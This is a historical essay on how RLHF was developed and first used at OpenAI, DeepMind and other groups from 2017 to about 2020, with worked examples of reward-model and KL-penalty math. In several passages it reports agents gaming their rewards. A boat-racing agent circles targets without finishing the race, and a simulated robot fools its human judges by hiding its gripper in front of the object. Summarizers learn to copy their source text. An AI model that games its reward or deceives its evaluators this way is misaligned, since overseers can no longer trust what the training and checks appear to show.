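# Use of reinforcement learning from human feedback inside AI labs before it was published

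## How training on human preferences works, and what counts as using it first

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model to produce the outputs that people prefer. People compare the model's outputs, a separate model learns to predict which ones they will pick, and its predictions serve as the reward in further training. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed and published the method from 2017 on. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, published its own version in 2022. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022, and other developers of commercial language models soon trained theirs similarly.

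People disagree about whether the papers caused that spread. Competitors may have learned the method from them, known it already and lacked only proof that it was worth the money, or been using it privately all along. To tell these cases apart, we need to know when each lab started doing RLHF, which depends on what "doing RLHF" involves.

### Why a base model answers badly

A language model begins as a base model, trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. This training doesn't specifically reward answering questions. On a web page, a question may be followed by an answer or by more questions, and a base model can continue either way.

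Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline under a gambling law and some facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

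The knowledge was there in both cases. Users of GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI sold access to from 2020, learned to draw it out by putting a few worked examples in front of their request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Further training narrows the gap between the two. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that this training used less than 2% of the computing and data that went into the base model. So a lab that already had a strong base model could easily have supplied the computing for RLHF. If it held back, it more likely lacked the know-how or the human labels, or didn't believe the result would be worth the trouble.

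### The procedure, with numbers

OpenAI's language-model recipe changed little between *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) and the Ouyang paper of 2022. The later versions start with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the base model learns to imitate them. After this step, the model at least tries to answer.

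That model then writes several outputs for each prompt, and people compare them. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank between four and nine, which is efficient because ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that people could not consistently give fine-grained marks, such as a score out of ten, and that comparisons were almost as useful as marks in synthetic tests.

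People disagree even about comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the researchers themselves agreed on which summary was better only 73% of the time.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Usually it is a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced. The number has no meaning alone; what matters is the difference between two of them. If the reward model gives output A the score $r_A$ and output B the score $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

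$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 differ by 1, so the predicted chance is 73%. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would predict exactly the same. Training minimizes the pairwise loss

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the output that the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. If the person did choose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If they chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the correction to the scores is about 2.7 times as strong. After tens of thousands of comparisons the scores settle into a rough summary of what these particular labelers like. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72% of the time, and those of other labelers 70% of the time. Since those labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time,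 there was not much left to predict.

Reinforcement learning starts only at this stage. The language model writes an output in response to a prompt, and the reward model scores the whole output at once. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, then adjusts the language model to make outputs that scored better than expected more likely and those that scored worse less likely. It keeps each update small because a large update based on a noisy score can ruin a working model.

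Left to itself, this process goes wrong. The reward model has seen only outputs of the kind that people compared, and its scores for anything stranger are guesses. A language model that trains hard enough against those guesses will find the ones that are too high. OpenAI's remedy was to subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives the output, $\rho$ is the probability the starting model gave it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. The average of the log term over the model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is why the term is called a "KL penalty".

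With β = 0.1, an output that scores 1.2 and has become ten times as likely as it was at the start has a penalty of 0.1 × log 10, about 0.23, which leaves a reward of 0.97. Now suppose the reward model overrates a fifty-token output at 2.8, perhaps because it is wordy and flattering, and each token has become one and a half times as likely. The log term adds up over the tokens to about 20.3, so the penalty is 2.03 and the reward falls to 0.77, which is lower than the first output's reward despite the much higher score.

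β also affects how closely the trained model reflects disagreement among people. For a fixed reward model, the ideal model gives each output a probability proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write A or B, with their scores of 1.2 and 0.2. At β = 1, the ideal model chooses A over B 73% of the time, exactly as often as people prefer it. At β = 0.1, it writes A about 22,000 times as often as B, so a weak penalty turns a 73% majority into near-unanimity. Real training runs stop short of this ideal but move in the same direction, and Ziegler and colleagues found that letting the model drift further raised the reward but made the text less natural.

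Labs can repeat the cycle by having people compare outputs of the improved model and training a new reward model on the larger set of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning, because without it their models got worse at some standard language tests. Much of the papers is about practical fixes like this. When outside researchers later rebuilt the summarization work from scratch, they listed more than twenty implementation details.

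RLHF is no longer central to this stage of training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a shift from the single pipeline of 2022 to recipes built around large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and, in several 2026 models, around merging many specialist models into one. Human preferences are still used, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) lists "preference selection" among the work its crowd workers do.

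### Three kinds of training under one name

RLHF in the strict sense needs both a reward model and reinforcement learning. In 2022, people often used the term for training that had neither.

Preference-based fine-tuning is the wider family of methods that learn from human judgements of model outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers clearly falls outside it, because nobody judges a model's output.

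Fine-tuning on highly rated outputs is also a way of training on human preferences. People rate the model's outputs, and the model then trains to imitate the top-rated ones. OpenAI's version, FeedME, used outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7, along with answers that people had written. If a model writes ten outputs and two get top marks, FeedME trains on those two and discards the other eight. RLHF uses all ten, so the model also learns what to avoid. The model then learns from outputs that no person has rated, because the reward model can score them.

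A lab that repeatedly samples, rates and imitates outputs is pushing its model toward higher ratings. Some researchers call that reinforcement learning, and one could reasonably argue that the distinction is hair-splitting. But if every good output lands in the same top bucket, training doesn't push the model to do better than a typical output in that bucket. Other methods fall between these approaches. Lambert's *Lecture 1* (2026), which opens a course based on the textbook, describes rejection sampling, where a reward model picks the best of many outputs for the model to imitate, and direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons with no separate reward model.

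Whether "RLHF" is used loosely or strictly doesn't matter for most purposes, but it can change the date a lab is said to have first used it by a year or more. A lab that paid people to write model answers in 2020 had RLHF in the loose sense, but may have been far from having it in the strict sense.

People who follow the subject closely have already mistaken a similar method for RLHF. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement presented RLHF as the technique behind its InstructGPT models and said that these were now the default for customers. Hardly anyone noticed a footnote saying that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different" method. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts how its author spent months telling dozens of people about the odd habits that RLHF had supposedly given one of those models. Nobody objected, although the model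 had been trained with FeedME instead.

A later post on the forum, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accuses the company of deceit. One reply seems more accurate in saying that OpenAI told no explicit lie, but that its documentation was easy to misread and the company did little to clarify it. The footnote makes "lied" too strong, though "slightly different" understates the omission of reinforcement learning.

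Even the strict line between FeedME and RLHF is not clean. Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project, said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, then FeedME was indirectly copying RLHF's results.

### Three dates, three routes, three effects

For each lab, the history comes down to three dates.

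Three dates could count as a lab's first use of the method. The earliest is usually the first working internal result, when the lab has a model that people prefer to the model it started from. A project plan or a proposal in an essay is not enough. The second is the publication of the first document from which a competent outsider could copy the method. The third is the first product use, when customers get a model that the lab trained this way. Product use can come before or after publication, and some labs published without shipping anything. The time from the first working result to publication is the lab's internal lead, when others could not copy what it had.

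Publication is the hardest of these to define, because it depends on what there was to copy. Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper used the reward model, the PPO step and the KL penalty for tasks such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone. Evidence that the same method would make a general-purpose model follow instructions came in 2022. A competitor might have needed only the 2019 paper, or might have ignored the method until the 2022 evidence appeared.

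Methods spread through papers, released code and data, and people changing jobs. The code and data released for this method were incomplete. Ziegler and colleagues released training code that worked only with a model of 124 million parameters, about a sixth the size of the one in their main experiments. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 human comparisons, but their code could only run the trained models, not train new ones. People who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which settings fail and how to brief labelers, but this leaves very little record. Of the twenty people who wrote the Ouyang paper, two had left OpenAI by the time it appeared, and one was at Anthropic.

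Publication can then have one of three effects on a competitor:

- It supplies a missing method. The competitor did not know how to do this and now does.
- It shows that a known method pays off. The competitor knew the idea, or could have assembled it, and now thinks it worth the staff and the labeling budget.
- It adds nothing, because the competitor already had the method working or learned it by another route.

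The same paper can affect different labs in all three ways. The most useful fact for telling them apart is when the competitor first got the method working. If that was before the paper came out, the paper cannot have supplied the method, though it may still have raised the budget. If it was after, the length of the gap matters. A lab that has a large model trained within weeks had probably been working on the method already, while a lab that starts hiring labelers six months later probably had not, though it may have been slow for other reasons.

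A product can show that a method is worth using even if no paper is published. A lab that adopted RLHF in early 2023 may have been reacting to ChatGPT's popularity and not to anything it had read. In that case, the counterfactual effect of publishing, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is smaller than the timing suggests. The paper would still have mattered as the instructions the lab followed once it had decided to adopt RLHF.

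### How far to trust the evidence

Dated papers are the firmest evidence, but they establish only the latest date by which a method was working. The experiments in a paper from September 2019 were done months or more earlier, and the dates of experiments are seldom published. A paper's findings also can't be assumed to apply to the models on sale at the time unless it says so. The best evidence is often in footnotes and other small details. Ouyang and colleagues mention in a footnote that their training prompts came from customers using earlier InstructGPT models, which had been trained only on demonstrations.

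That footnote is a useful check on company statements. OpenAI's announcement says that the InstructGPT models had been in beta "for more than a year", and another of its notes dates an earlier version to January 2021. The models OpenAI had been selling under the InstructGPT name since then were trained with supervised fine-tuning, but someone reading only the announcement would conclude that they were trained with RLHF. The date is reliable because customers could see when a model became available, whereas everyone had to rely on OpenAI's wording for how it was trained.

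A third party repeating a lab's claim adds little evidence. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* calls the later davinci-003 a true RLHF model, unlike davinci-002. Scale supplied labelers to OpenAI, so it was well placed to know, but its post refers readers to OpenAI's documentation for the details, so the two are not really separate sources.

Recollections can supply details that documents omit, such as who believed in the method, when they started and why. Paul Christiano, who led the OpenAI team behind the summarization work, writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. If he is right, the early papers did more to change researchers' minds than to introduce a new idea. But this is his memory of his own conversations, in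 an essay about whether his work did harm, so it deserves less weight than a dated paper. Recollections deserve more weight when a document from the time agrees, or when the person is admitting something awkward.

A lack of publications proves very little about whether a lab used RLHF, because a lab that used it privately and published nothing would look the same from outside as one that had never tried it.

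## The 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind

On 12 June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind released a joint paper that made it possible for a modern AI lab to copy RLHF in the strict sense, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robots and Atari games, not language models. They showed that people could teach an agent a task just by choosing between pairs of short video clips, and that a few hundred to a few thousand choices were often enough.

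### From an essay to a project

Paul Christiano dates his first post on the idea to 2015. In an early, undated essay on the website Arbital, *Efficient feedback*, he considers a system that answers questions. The usual approach was to have people write answers for the system to imitate. He thought this left out most of the task, because it gave no credit to a good answer that differed from the human one and pushed the system to answer as a person would even where it could do better. People could instead score the system's own answers, but those answers change as the system learns, so people would have to keep scoring them, and every new system would need a new set of scores.

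Christiano's solution was to train an "evaluator" to predict the ratings and use it to train the answering system, with both learning in parallel. He wondered whether the evaluator should give scores or comparisons. Comparisons would still make sense after the answers had improved, whereas a scale of scores would need constant adjustment. Apart from the base model, this is most of the method OpenAI later used for its chatbots, but there was no evidence yet that it worked. Christiano called the approach very straightforward and suspected that getting it to work well would be hard.

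Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and made learning from human feedback his project. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he recalls that he considered starting with synthetic feedback, in which a program replaces the person and always prefers the clip with the higher true score. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, convinced him that using real people from the start would be more compelling.

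This was good advice if Christiano is right that most machine learning researchers, and many people working on AI alignment, thought human evaluations too expensive to be practical. A program gives feedback for free and never gets tired or misreads a clip, so sceptics could have accepted a synthetic result and still thought human feedback impractical. Documents from the period support his claim that people had this worry, but not his claim about how many did. In the Arbital essay he describes the expense of human feedback as an obstacle even to running experiments, and the 2017 paper opens with the problem that rating everything by hand is "prohibitively expensive" for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

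Amodei described the small effort behind the paper a month after publication, in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. OpenAI then had about 55 people, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to join in a few weeks.

### Why a safety team wanted it

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which somebody normally has to write as a formula. In its announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI said it wanted to avoid this because a simple stand-in for a complex goal, or a complex goal that is slightly wrong, can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behavior. Amodei's favorite example was a boat-racing game that gave points for passing targets along the course. The agent circled a small lagoon full of targets without finishing the race.

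He told Wiblin that most real goals are harder to specify than this, because no short formula captures them. His examples were carrying on a conversation, and being a personal assistant who schedules things for you without passing your private information to your boss. So one of the paper's authors was publicly describing something like ChatGPT as a target for the method five years before ChatGPT existed. He meant it as an example of a goal that is hard to write down, though, and there's no sign of a product plan.

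Christiano's longer-term goal was to align AI. He thought the simplest plausible way to do this was to have people evaluate what a system does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble with more capable systems, because people can't always judge consequences and because a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. The fixes that interested him also involved learning from expensive human judgement, so he needed someone to show that the basic version was affordable. In a 2021 interview with Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he called RLHF the most basic technique available. It depends on one clear assumption, that a person can tell which of two behaviors is better.

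Amodei also wanted to win over his colleagues. He said many people at OpenAI doubted that anyone could do useful safety work yet. Some of them saw from the paper what he meant by concrete safety work, while others saw ordinary machine learning with no obvious connection to the powerful systems he worried about. The second group had a point, because anyone who wants an agent to do something that is hard to score can use the method, whether or not they care about safety. OpenAI recommended it for such problems when it released the code.

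The clearest explanation of why the labs published the work is in DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, where Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that safety research "needs to be open and collaborative" so that people adopt the best practices as widely as possible. If that is the aim, a competitor who copies the method is a success. Neither lab's announcement raised the possibility that the work would speed up AI in general. Amodei told Wiblin he thought his work might accelerate progress a little, but that the effect was probably minor.

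### What people did, and what the agents learned

The agent starts by acting at random. Every so often, a person sees two clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls it a tie or clicks "can't tell". A small neural network called the reward predictor serves as the reward model. It uses the same pairwise formula as the reward models for OpenAI's later language models, except that it predicts a reward for each moment of the clip and adds these up. The agent trains on these rewards, and the person then compares clips of its improved behavior.

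Most of the inventive parts of the method dealt with human error or saved human time. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people chose at random 10% of the time. Suppose the predictor rates clip A ten points above clip B, and a contractor clicks B by mistake. The plain formula gives a loss of about 10, which would change the predictor a lot because of one error. With the allowance for random choices, the predictor never gives B less than a 5% chance, so the loss stops at about 3.

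They also trained three predictors on different samples of the choices, and showed people the pairs of clips for which the three predictions differed most. This was meant to make each choice more informative, but on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Contractors had to play an Atari game for five minutes before judging it. They also got explicit rules. For the one-legged robot called Hopper, for example, the first priority was that it moved to the right, and its height broke ties. Rules like these come close to restating the reward the researchers had hidden from the agent. So the benchmark experiments tested whether a person could convey a known goal by choosing between clips, not whether a model could learn what people like, which the later language work needed.

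On the eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the synthetic labeler, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behavior that usually leads to reward later. Human feedback was between half as efficient and equally as efficient as synthetic feedback, except on the four-legged Ant robot, where it was more efficient. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which proved to be a useful hint.

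The seven Atari games were harder, and the researchers used 5,500 human comparisons for each. Training on synthetic comparisons matched or came close to training on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong. It reached that level slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on SpaceInvaders and Breakout. Human comparisons worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. With human feedback the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because very short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the true reward. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so it learns very little from the game's score, but the contractors rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

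These comparisons are rough. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, whereas the others are averages of three or five. For two of the eight robot tasks, one of the paper's authors gave the feedback because time was short. The general pattern over fifteen tasks is believable, but I wouldn't rely on the ranking for any one of them.

 

The backflip was the main demonstration because the simulator has no reward for backflips. The Hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, which produced a clumsier flip. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300. Leike, Martic and Legg listed the backflip among the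 behaviors a non-expert could teach in as little as 30 minutes. That overstated the evidence, because the paper's own researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviors.

### How much people had to watch

According to the June version of the paper, people judged less than 1% of the agent's behavior. The conference version and DeepMind's announcement gave the figure as about 0.1%. The settings in the paper suggest a share nearer the first figure. A full Atari run lasted 50 million timesteps, and 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover 275,000 of them, or about 0.55%. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes out of some 70 hours of simulated experience, or about 1%.

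Using comparisons kept the cost of human feedback low. Fifty million timesteps is more than 900 hours of play at the speed the contractors saw it, too much to pay a person to watch for every run. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of that labor at roughly $36, at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing. They concluded that there was little left to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further.

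DeepMind's researchers were less satisfied, and wrote that several hundred to several thousand pairs was still too many for real-world problems. Google DeepMind has kept working on this. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that learns more from each human choice by updating the reward model and the language model as the choices arrive.

The 2017 agents also needed feedback throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent exploited the predictor's mistakes, the same problem that OpenAI later used the KL penalty against. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. A simulated robot fooled the people judging it by putting its gripper between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, so that it only appeared to be holding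 it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

### What university researchers had already done

Hardly any of the method's components were new, and Christiano and colleagues said so. In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had introduced TAMER, a system that learned a reward function from a human trainer's feedback, though on tasks simple enough to learn quickly. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published work on learning from preferences in 2011 and 2012, and the 2017 paper follows "the same basic approach" as theirs. Its method of asking people for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. Another group applied preference learning to dialogue systems, also in 2012. Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz published a preliminary survey of the field in 2013, and Wirth and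 others published a full one in 2017.

These systems were small. Akrour's group worked on problems with four degrees of freedom or a limited set of discrete states, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Wilson's group made a similar assumption and simulated the human. With a short list of features, learning what a person wants means finding a few weights, which takes few comparisons. An Atari agent has no such list, so its reward predictor takes in 28,224 pixel values at a time and has to learn from people's choices that, for example, running out of oxygen in Seaquest is bad. Before 2017 it was reasonable to expect that this would take far more human judgements than anyone would pay for.

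The main contribution of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was to scale up learning from human feedback to deep reinforcement learning. The researchers used neural networks in place of the hand-coded features in earlier work by Riad Akrour's group. They also had people compare short clips instead of whole runs, and so collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times as much human time. They claimed to have the first evidence that such techniques could scale up economically to the best reinforcement learning systems of the day.

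For people who already followed preference-based reinforcement learning, the paper mostly showed that a known method worked well. Deep learning labs that had ignored that literature also learned the method itself from the paper. It is harder to judge what would have happened without the paper. Other researchers were scaling up related methods at the time, such as inferring a reward from demonstrations, so someone would probably have done similar work before long, but this is a guess.

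### How long the lead was

Christiano started full-time in 2017 and the paper came out on 12 June, so the project took less than six months from his arrival. An Atari run took about a day. If building the system and writing the paper each took some weeks, the labs probably had a working result one to four months before publication.

No document gives the date of the first success, and "full-time" does not rule out earlier part-time work. DeepMind's researchers may have started thinking about the problem sooner, since Jan Leike had co-written a 2016 workshop paper on agents that are penalized for observing their rewards. But a lead of a full year looks very unlikely, because in June 2016 Amodei, Christiano and four others had just published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda that listed the shortage of human supervision as an open problem.

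Outsiders had what they needed to copy the method almost at once. The paper's appendices give the network sizes, the learning rates, the labeling schedule and the instructions for contractors. In August 2017 OpenAI released RL-Teacher, which it described in *Gathering human feedback*. The release included a reward predictor, an example agent and a web page for comparing clips, in under 1,000 lines of Python excluding the agents. It came with three learning algorithms, including PPO, which OpenAI later used on its language models.

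Three of the paper's six authors worked at DeepMind, so DeepMind did not need to copy the method from OpenAI. Google's AI researchers may have later learned other things from OpenAI's language-model papers, but not the basic method. The know-how also soon reached Google Brain, then a separate research group from DeepMind, because Tom Brown, one of the OpenAI authors, had moved there by the time Christiano and colleagues published the conference version.

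All these groups had a method that worked on games and simulated robots. Christiano wanted to move on to language models straight away, but the prototype he built with his colleague Alec Radford in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up.

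## OpenAI's language-model work from 2017 to 2020

OpenAI published its first result with language models a little over two years after the paper on games and simulated robots, and took another year to get a result it could build a product on. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls planning to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of something more ambitious around the end of that year. He estimates that both timelines were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

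### Waiting for a language model worth training

The prototype Christiano built with Radford in mid-2017 used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard kind of language model at the time. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read, so it tends to lose track of longer passages. In April, Radford had published an LSTM trained to write product reviews. Christiano gives no numbers for the prototype and doesn't say what task they tried.

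A weak language model is a poor starting point for RLHF, at least in the form OpenAI later used. People can only choose among outputs the model already writes, so if all of them ramble, their choices provide little information. The reward model starts as a copy of the same language model, so it has the same limited ability to interpret text. The KL penalty also keeps the trained model close to the weak original.

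Christiano places the prototype before the release of transformers, the type of network behind every GPT model, which is nearly right. Google researchers published the transformer design on 12 June 2017, the same day as the RLHF paper, but nobody had yet used it for a large general-purpose language model. Christiano's project needed such a model, and OpenAI published its first, GPT, in June 2018, just as his deadline ran out.

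Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, and Christiano remembers him as more convinced that language models were the right place to work. Irving saw RLHF as a first step toward debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges the argument. Christiano's next step was amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with help from copies of an AI system, and the system learns from the answers. Both ideas need a model that can handle language, which an Atari agent can't, and a reliable way to train it on human judgement. So the safety researchers had their own reasons for wanting RLHF to work on language models, well before anyone had a product in mind.

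In 2018 Irving started a larger team. It had to build much of its own software for training large models because colleagues were working on GPT-2 at the same time. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and the team published its first RLHF results that September.

The dates of the papers fit Christiano's memory. Counting from mid-2017, he had allowed about 12 months for the first project, which took about 27, or 2.25 times as long. He had allowed about 18 months for the amplification prototype. OpenAI published similar work, a system that summarizes whole books piece by piece, in September 2021, after about 51 months. That is 2.8 times as long, though a first working version presumably came some months before the paper. In the comments under his essay, he admits that he was further off about model size, by about two orders of magnitude. He had expected debate and similar methods to start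 working on models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3.

### Cheerful stories and copied summaries

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest one. They began with two tasks about style, in which the model received 32 to 64 tokens from a novel and wrote the next 24. Labelers supplied by Scale AI picked the best of four continuations, which meant the most positive and happy one in the first task and the most vividly descriptive one in the second.

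After training on 5,000 human choices, the model wrote continuations that people preferred to the untrained model's 88% of the time on the cheerful task and 86% on the descriptive one. The paper's introduction gives a single figure of 86%. Training on 20,000 choices gave no better results. In one passage, where three people walk up to the counter of a police station, the untrained model had the constable ask whether he could help, while the trained model had him stand up and smile, obviously pleased to see them.

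The researchers also trained a model using scores from a classifier that had learned to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews as the reward. People preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time. This is better evidence for RLHF than the comparison with the untrained model, because a classifier is the obvious cheap substitute for human labelers. But the comparison was fairly easy to win, because the classifier had learned from reviews and the task was fiction.

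For summarization, the team collected 60,000 labeler choices between summaries of news articles and another 60,000 for Reddit posts. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to the untrained model's more than 90% of the time. They also preferred them to summaries written by people, 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit.

Ziegler and colleagues were right to find those last two figures worrying, because their models had learned to copy. The models lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. They skipped greetings and other preamble, so the researchers called them "smart copiers". But labelers slightly preferred summaries that were just the first three sentences of the text, an even simpler method that needs no training.

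Copying kept most of the summaries truthful. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind from each model. The model trained on human feedback made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The imitation model paraphrased more but did it badly, often swapping names.

The team instructed labelers to penalize inaccuracy but gave no instructions about copying. A labeler in a hurry can also check for copying much faster than for accuracy. Whatever the causes, labelers and researchers wanted different things, so the reinforcement learning worked as designed but optimized a reward that didn't match what the team wanted. When two of the researchers picked the best of four Reddit summaries, they chose the same one 61% of the time. A researcher and a labeler agreed only 38%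 of the time, compared with 25% for random picking.

Part of the trouble was that the team collected choices throughout training, so that people always judged the current model's outputs. Scale therefore had to return labels quickly and had little time to check them, and sometimes nobody noticed a drop in quality until the training run had finished. Any bug in the labeling, the reward model or the reinforcement learning stopped all three. The researchers wrote in the paper that they planned to collect choices in large batches instead.

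During one training run, a bug introduced by a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, which normally kept the model's output close to ordinary English. Flipping only the reward would have produced gibberish. With both flipped, the model wrote fluent text optimized for the lowest human ratings. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished.

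By September 2019, OpenAI had RLHF in the strict sense working on a language model, if "working" means that people preferred the result to the starting model. The experiments needed a GPT-2 model, so they probably date from late 2018 at the earliest, and OpenAI probably had the method for less than a year before publishing it. OpenAI published the full training method, including learning rates and batch sizes, and some of the human preference data. It had released the 774-million-parameter base model the month before. The public training code supported only the smallest GPT-2 and the simpler case in which people judge the starting model's outputs once, before training.

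Competitors could have copied the method from this paper but had little reason to. RLHF could make stories more cheerful. On summarization, the one task with obvious commercial value, a model trained on 60,000 human choices did slightly worse than copying an article's first three sentences.

### Other people training text systems on human ratings

Christiano has argued that others would eventually have done RLHF without him. Several groups outside OpenAI were training text systems on human ratings between 2017 and 2019, and their work is the best evidence for judging that claim.

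Work on machine translation came first. Julia Kreutzer and Stefan Riezler's group at Heidelberg had tried to improve an e-commerce site's translations of product titles using 148,000 star ratings from its users, with disappointing results. They suspected that the ratings were unreliable, so for *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler collected a small number of careful ratings. Sixteen students fluent in German and English rated 800 translated sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings, adding a large set of automatically scored translations so that it wouldn't just memorize the 800. They then ran reinforcement learning against the reward model.

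This is RLHF in the strict sense, applied to text, sixteen months before OpenAI published its version. The system's score on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation, rose only from 27.0 to 28.1. Training on a full set of human translations of TED talks would have added up to 7 points. The paper reports no human comparison of translations from before and after training.

Kreutzer and colleagues also had people compare pairs of translations, and trained a reward model on these choices with the formula from OpenAI and DeepMind's 2017 paper. Ratings worked slightly better than comparisons. OpenAI chose comparisons because its early labelers gave ratings that bunched around 7 and 8 and drifted as the model improved. Kreutzer's group at Heidelberg had partly addressed this problem by adjusting for each rater's habits. Their experiment used 800 sentences, so it is weak evidence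 about which approach is better at scale.

Amazon had far more data. In *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (2019), Yi, Goel and colleagues, most of them in Amazon's Alexa group, used conversations between members of the public and chatbots from a university competition. Annotators answered four yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it was on topic and whether they wanted to continue the conversation. The researchers trained a model to predict these answers, then used its predictions to choose among 15 candidate replies and as an extra term in supervised training. They found that both methods improved the replies.

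They did no reinforcement learning, so this is preference-based fine-tuning in the wider sense. They also trained their chatbot to imitate about 370,000 conversations that users had rated highly. This is close to what OpenAI later called FeedME, except that the replies came from other teams' chatbots rather than the model's own earlier outputs.

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at MIT thought that asking people for judgements was the wrong approach. They wrote that having people press a button to show their preferences "does not scale", and cited the 2017 paper as an example. They put more than 40 chatbots online and inferred what users liked from their replies, using signals such as sentiment, length and how often a reply contained "ha".

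Christiano remembers hearing much the same objection before 2017, and the MIT team raised it in print two years after he had published evidence against it. The team had some evidence for it. Its website let users vote the chatbots' replies up or down, but few did, and a chatbot trained on the votes got lower ratings than one trained on the sentiment of users' replies. But voting was optional for people who were there to chat. At OpenAI, choosing between outputs was the labelers' whole task, so the team didn't depend on optional feedback.

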